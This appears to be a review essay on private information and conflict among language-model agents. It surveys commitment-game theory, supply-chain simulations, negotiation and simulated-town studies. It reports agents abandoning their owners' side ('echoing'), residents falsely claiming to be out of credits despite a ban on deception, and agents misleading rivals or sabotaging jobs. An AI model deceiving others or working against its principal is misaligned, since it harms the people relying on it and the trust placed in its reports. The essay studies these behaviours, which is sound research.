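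Disclosure fails to prevent conflict when the proof would also reveal something the other side could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers little, and the second country goes to war if its army is strong. Inspectors could verify the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point. The first country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't attack if the two seem equally likely, but it would if it knew. The second country therefore refuses inspection, and the two fight a war they could have avoided.

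DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that disclose private information only under certain conditions. The second country's program lets the inspectors in only if the first country's program is already committed to offering a fair split and not exploiting the weak point. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and plays the strategy that hurts the other side most. They prove that such programs can support, as an equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while being punished, including every efficient one. Because the disclosures are verified, the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit no longer applies.

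Two programs that each wait for the other to commit could wait forever. To prevent this, each program discloses its private information and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. A program that cheats can exploit this unconditional cooperation, but it gains at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{-2} - 1$ times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this gain but lengthens the chain of simulations.

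The scheme depends on strong assumptions:

- An agent can stay silent but can't fake a disclosure.
- Each agent can verify that the code it reads is the code that will act.
- Sharing the code doesn't give away the secret along with it.
- The agents can consult a common source of random numbers.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time could do all this. They suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to take a forbidden fact out. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical, and that agents from different developers may have incompatible ways of committing themselves. A rival also can't tell what a language model will do by reading its billions of numerical weights.

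The method also works only for claims that can be verified. Bob's assistant can show a calendar entry to prove that he has guests coming, but it has no document to prove that the robot is worth 0.8 credits to him.

### Four firms and their orders

Two short papers from the AAMAS 2026 conference on autonomous agents vary what agents with separate interests know. Both use the Beer Game, a classic management exercise. In it, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next firm up the supply chain, and each tries to minimise its own costs for storage and unfilled orders. Deliveries arrive late, so small changes in customers' demand tend to grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

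In *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran each version 32 times for 20 periods. The table shows the median variance of orders when all four firms used the same model, where lower is better.

| Model | Without shared information | With shared information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
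| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

Sharing information helped every model. GPT-5's average variance fell from 31.4 to 13.7, a much larger drop than in its median, so sharing seems to have prevented some very bad runs. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 lowered the median variance more than sharing did, but with DeepSeek, sharing lowered it slightly more than switching from V3 to R1. The agents also paid too little attention to stock they had already ordered, a mistake a firm can avoid without seeing anyone else's records. For example, a firm that is ten crates short may order ten, see nothing arrive the next week, and order ten more.

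When DeepSeek agents in a supply chain had no shared information, giving one upstream firm a better model lowered that firm's costs but raised the other firms' costs by more, so the chain's total cost rose. Total cost was lowest when all four firms had the better model and shared information.

In a companion paper, *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) let only two neighbouring firms share information. They report that this helped about as much as sharing among all four, but give no figures for the comparison. If the result holds up, firms could get most of the benefit without sharing information with the whole chain. In a chain of small Llama models, the researchers also replaced the two sharing firms' models with stronger ones, and orders became about as steady as in a chain made up entirely of a mid-sized Qwen model.

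In both papers, the experimenters decided who shared what, the information was accurate, and no firm could withhold or inflate its figures. The results show that truthful information is valuable to agents with separate interests, but not whether such agents would provide it. Neither paper specifies exactly which figures the firms shared, which matters because a firm might be willing to reveal its stock levels but not its costs.

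### Agents that change sides

Language models don't always keep pursuing their owners' interests, although bargaining theory assumes that agents do. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. Each agent had its own goals, tools and reasoning, and the two shared only their messages. In some conversations, an agent dropped its role and began to talk like its partner. One customer agent started to write as if it were the hotel and put together a package for the guest. The hotel's agent didn't correct it and accepted the package.

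Across more than 2,500 conversations, including some medical consultations, the rate of this echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the kind of deal. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. GPT-5 echoed least on average among the reasoning models. Echoing usually appeared after seven or more turns, and customers were more prone to it than sellers. Requiring agents to answer in a structured format cut the rate to 9%.

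About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed deal, so counting deals would not have revealed the echoing. The researchers checked only those conversations for echoing. They used GPT-4o as the judge, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

The study can't show that privacy caused the echoing, because every agent in it had private goals. An agent that could read its partner's instructions might echo its partner even more easily, because its prompt would describe both roles. Newer models may also keep to their roles better. Still, echoing is a problem for anyone who designs incentives, because a payment rule that makes honesty profitable for Bob has little effect on Bob's assistant once it has started to work for Alice.

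### Five towns and their false alarms

Emergence World, from Akkil and colleagues, is a simulated town with ten residents. Each has a private record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. Many of the town's more than 120 tools work only in certain places. For example, a resident must go to the library to do research or to the police station to file a complaint, so what residents can do, as well as what they see, depends on where they are. Residents can propose laws at the town hall, and a proposal that wins 70% of the vote takes effect. Residents who run out of energy die, and recharging costs credits.

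Akkil and colleagues ran five towns for 15 days each. All had the same roles, rules and starting resources, but different models.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 | 5 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose, then levelled off | 15 | 12 |
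| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Many within days | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 | 0 |

The Grok town died out within four days, after a series of punches, thefts and acts of revenge. The residents of the GPT-5-mini town died without casting a vote. The table shows one run per town, but repeated runs ended in broadly the same way.

These differences are not evidence about the effect of private information, because only the model varied. Residents kept private memories in every town, whether or not it survived. Some of the conflict was also scripted. One resident's role was to provoke disagreement, and another's was to know more than everyone else and use that knowledge.

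The deceptions are more relevant because most of the confirmed cases involved the kind of misreporting that worries economists. A resident told others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, while its account still held some. The table counts a plea to five neighbours as five deceptions, so there were fewer separate episodes than it suggests. This misreporting was most common in the town with no crimes and the most laws. The rules had forbidden deception from the start, so a ban alone didn't stop it.

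A central authority could easily have stopped the false claims. Akkil and colleagues caught them because the software kept a ledger of every payment. Residents' prompts already listed the rough range of each neighbour's credits, and a program could have attached the exact balance to every plea. It would not have needed to ask residents for their balances or give them an incentive to be honest, because the software already had that information. But the program could not have stopped a resident from exaggerating how much it wanted a law to pass.

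### Conflict with almost nothing hidden

Agents can also fail each other when they have few secrets. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small models energy, which they used up by generating text. Larger models used more per token. Each day the agents recommended actions to one another, and then each chose a job, made a donation or did nothing. If several agents solved the same job, they split the reward. An agent with no energy left shut down until another agent donated some.

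In the study by Hansen and colleagues, conflicting interests did more harm than hidden facts. Every agent could see the others' energy, size and five most recent actions, so mainly their choices for the current day stayed private. When the instructions told agents to maximise their own energy, they picked the same job as another agent 12.8 times per run and never donated. They also more often recommended one job to several rivals while planning to do a different one themselves. When the researchers offered an easy way to sabotage jobs, only one agent used it, four times in all.

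With the shared goal of maximising everyone's energy, clashes fell to 8.6 per run, partly because fewer agents were competing for jobs. But none of the five agents earned as much energy as it spent, whereas the three smallest had earned more than they spent when they competed. The small agents could see that the larger ones had shut down, and they kept donating energy to revive them. One spent 29% of its turns on donations and shut down in two of the five runs. The largest model earned only 0.36 units of energy for each unit it spent, so reviving it usually wasted energy. Seeing which agents needed help and sharing a goal left the group with less energy, which a central controller could have avoided by comparing what each agent earned and spent.

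Two other versions changed what the agents knew, but neither isolates the effect of private information. One removed the recommendations, and clashes rose to about 21 per run under both goals, but the recommendations had also given agents a chance to plan. In the other, Hansen and colleagues removed all memory of earlier days. Competing agents then chose hard jobs 57% of the time instead of 38%, while clashes changed little. But each agent lost its own history as well as everyone else's, and a model that can't remember its failures will overreach regardless of what its neighbours know. With five runs per version, small differences could also be due to chance.

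### Who gains from openness

The case against pooling information is strongest when one side has more power. Suppose Alice's assistant could read Bob's true value $v$ and name a price that he must accept or refuse. It would charge him almost $v$ whenever $v$ exceeded Alice's cost. Every worthwhile swap would take place, and the total gain would rise from 9/64 to 1/6, but Alice would get all of it. Bob's expected gain would fall from 0.070 to nothing. Bob is therefore right to keep his value private unless something else protects him, and the same is true of the country with the weak point.

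Secrecy can also preserve an agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob promise to do each other's chores if one of them falls ill. Both benefit as long as neither knows who will need help. If they could read each other's medical records first, the healthier one might refuse, and the other would lose the protection just when it became valuable.

The effect of hiding actions is harder to judge. In Emergence World, the victim and any bystanders always learn who committed a theft. This discourages theft, but it also lets the victim retaliate. Hiding the thief's identity might therefore reduce feuds but increase thefts.

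Defenders of pooling can reply that privacy also protects the strong and the dishonest. A resident that claims to be poor despite having a full account takes credits from neighbours who may need them. As a compromise, a trusted controller could read private facts but use them only for purposes their owners have approved. In the territorial dispute, it could confirm the army's strength without revealing the weak point. Both sides would then have to trust the controller, and it would become the most valuable target in the system for anyone who wanted the secret.

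### A test with a known ceiling

The robot booking would make a good experiment, because theory predicts how well rational agents can do. Researchers could draw a few hundred pairs of values and costs and use the same pairs in every version. They would vary whether the assistants can see neither figure, one, or both, and whether each assistant serves its own owner or both owners. They would also compare having no controller with having one that collects reports, one that can check them, and one that can impose a swap.

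If private information causes the loss, revealing both figures should raise the total gain even when each assistant serves only its owner. If conflicting interests cause most of it, revealing the figures should barely change the gain until the assistants share a goal. With skilful, self-interested agents, a controller that only collects reports should achieve at most 84% of the possible gain, while one that can check reports or compel agents should come close to 100%. A similar test could have agents contribute to a common fund, with contributions visible in some versions and hidden in others, to find out whether visibility encourages generosity or revenge.

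Language-model assistants might well beat 84% without any authority, because they tell the truth more often than their owners' interests require. If they do, researchers should replace one of them with an assistant trained to maximise its owner's gain. If Alice's assistant stays honest and Bob's understates his value by the amount that maximises his expected gain, the pair still collects 89% of the possible total under the simple averaging rule. But Alice's expected gain falls from 0.083 to 0.037, so the researchers need to report each owner's gain as well as the total.
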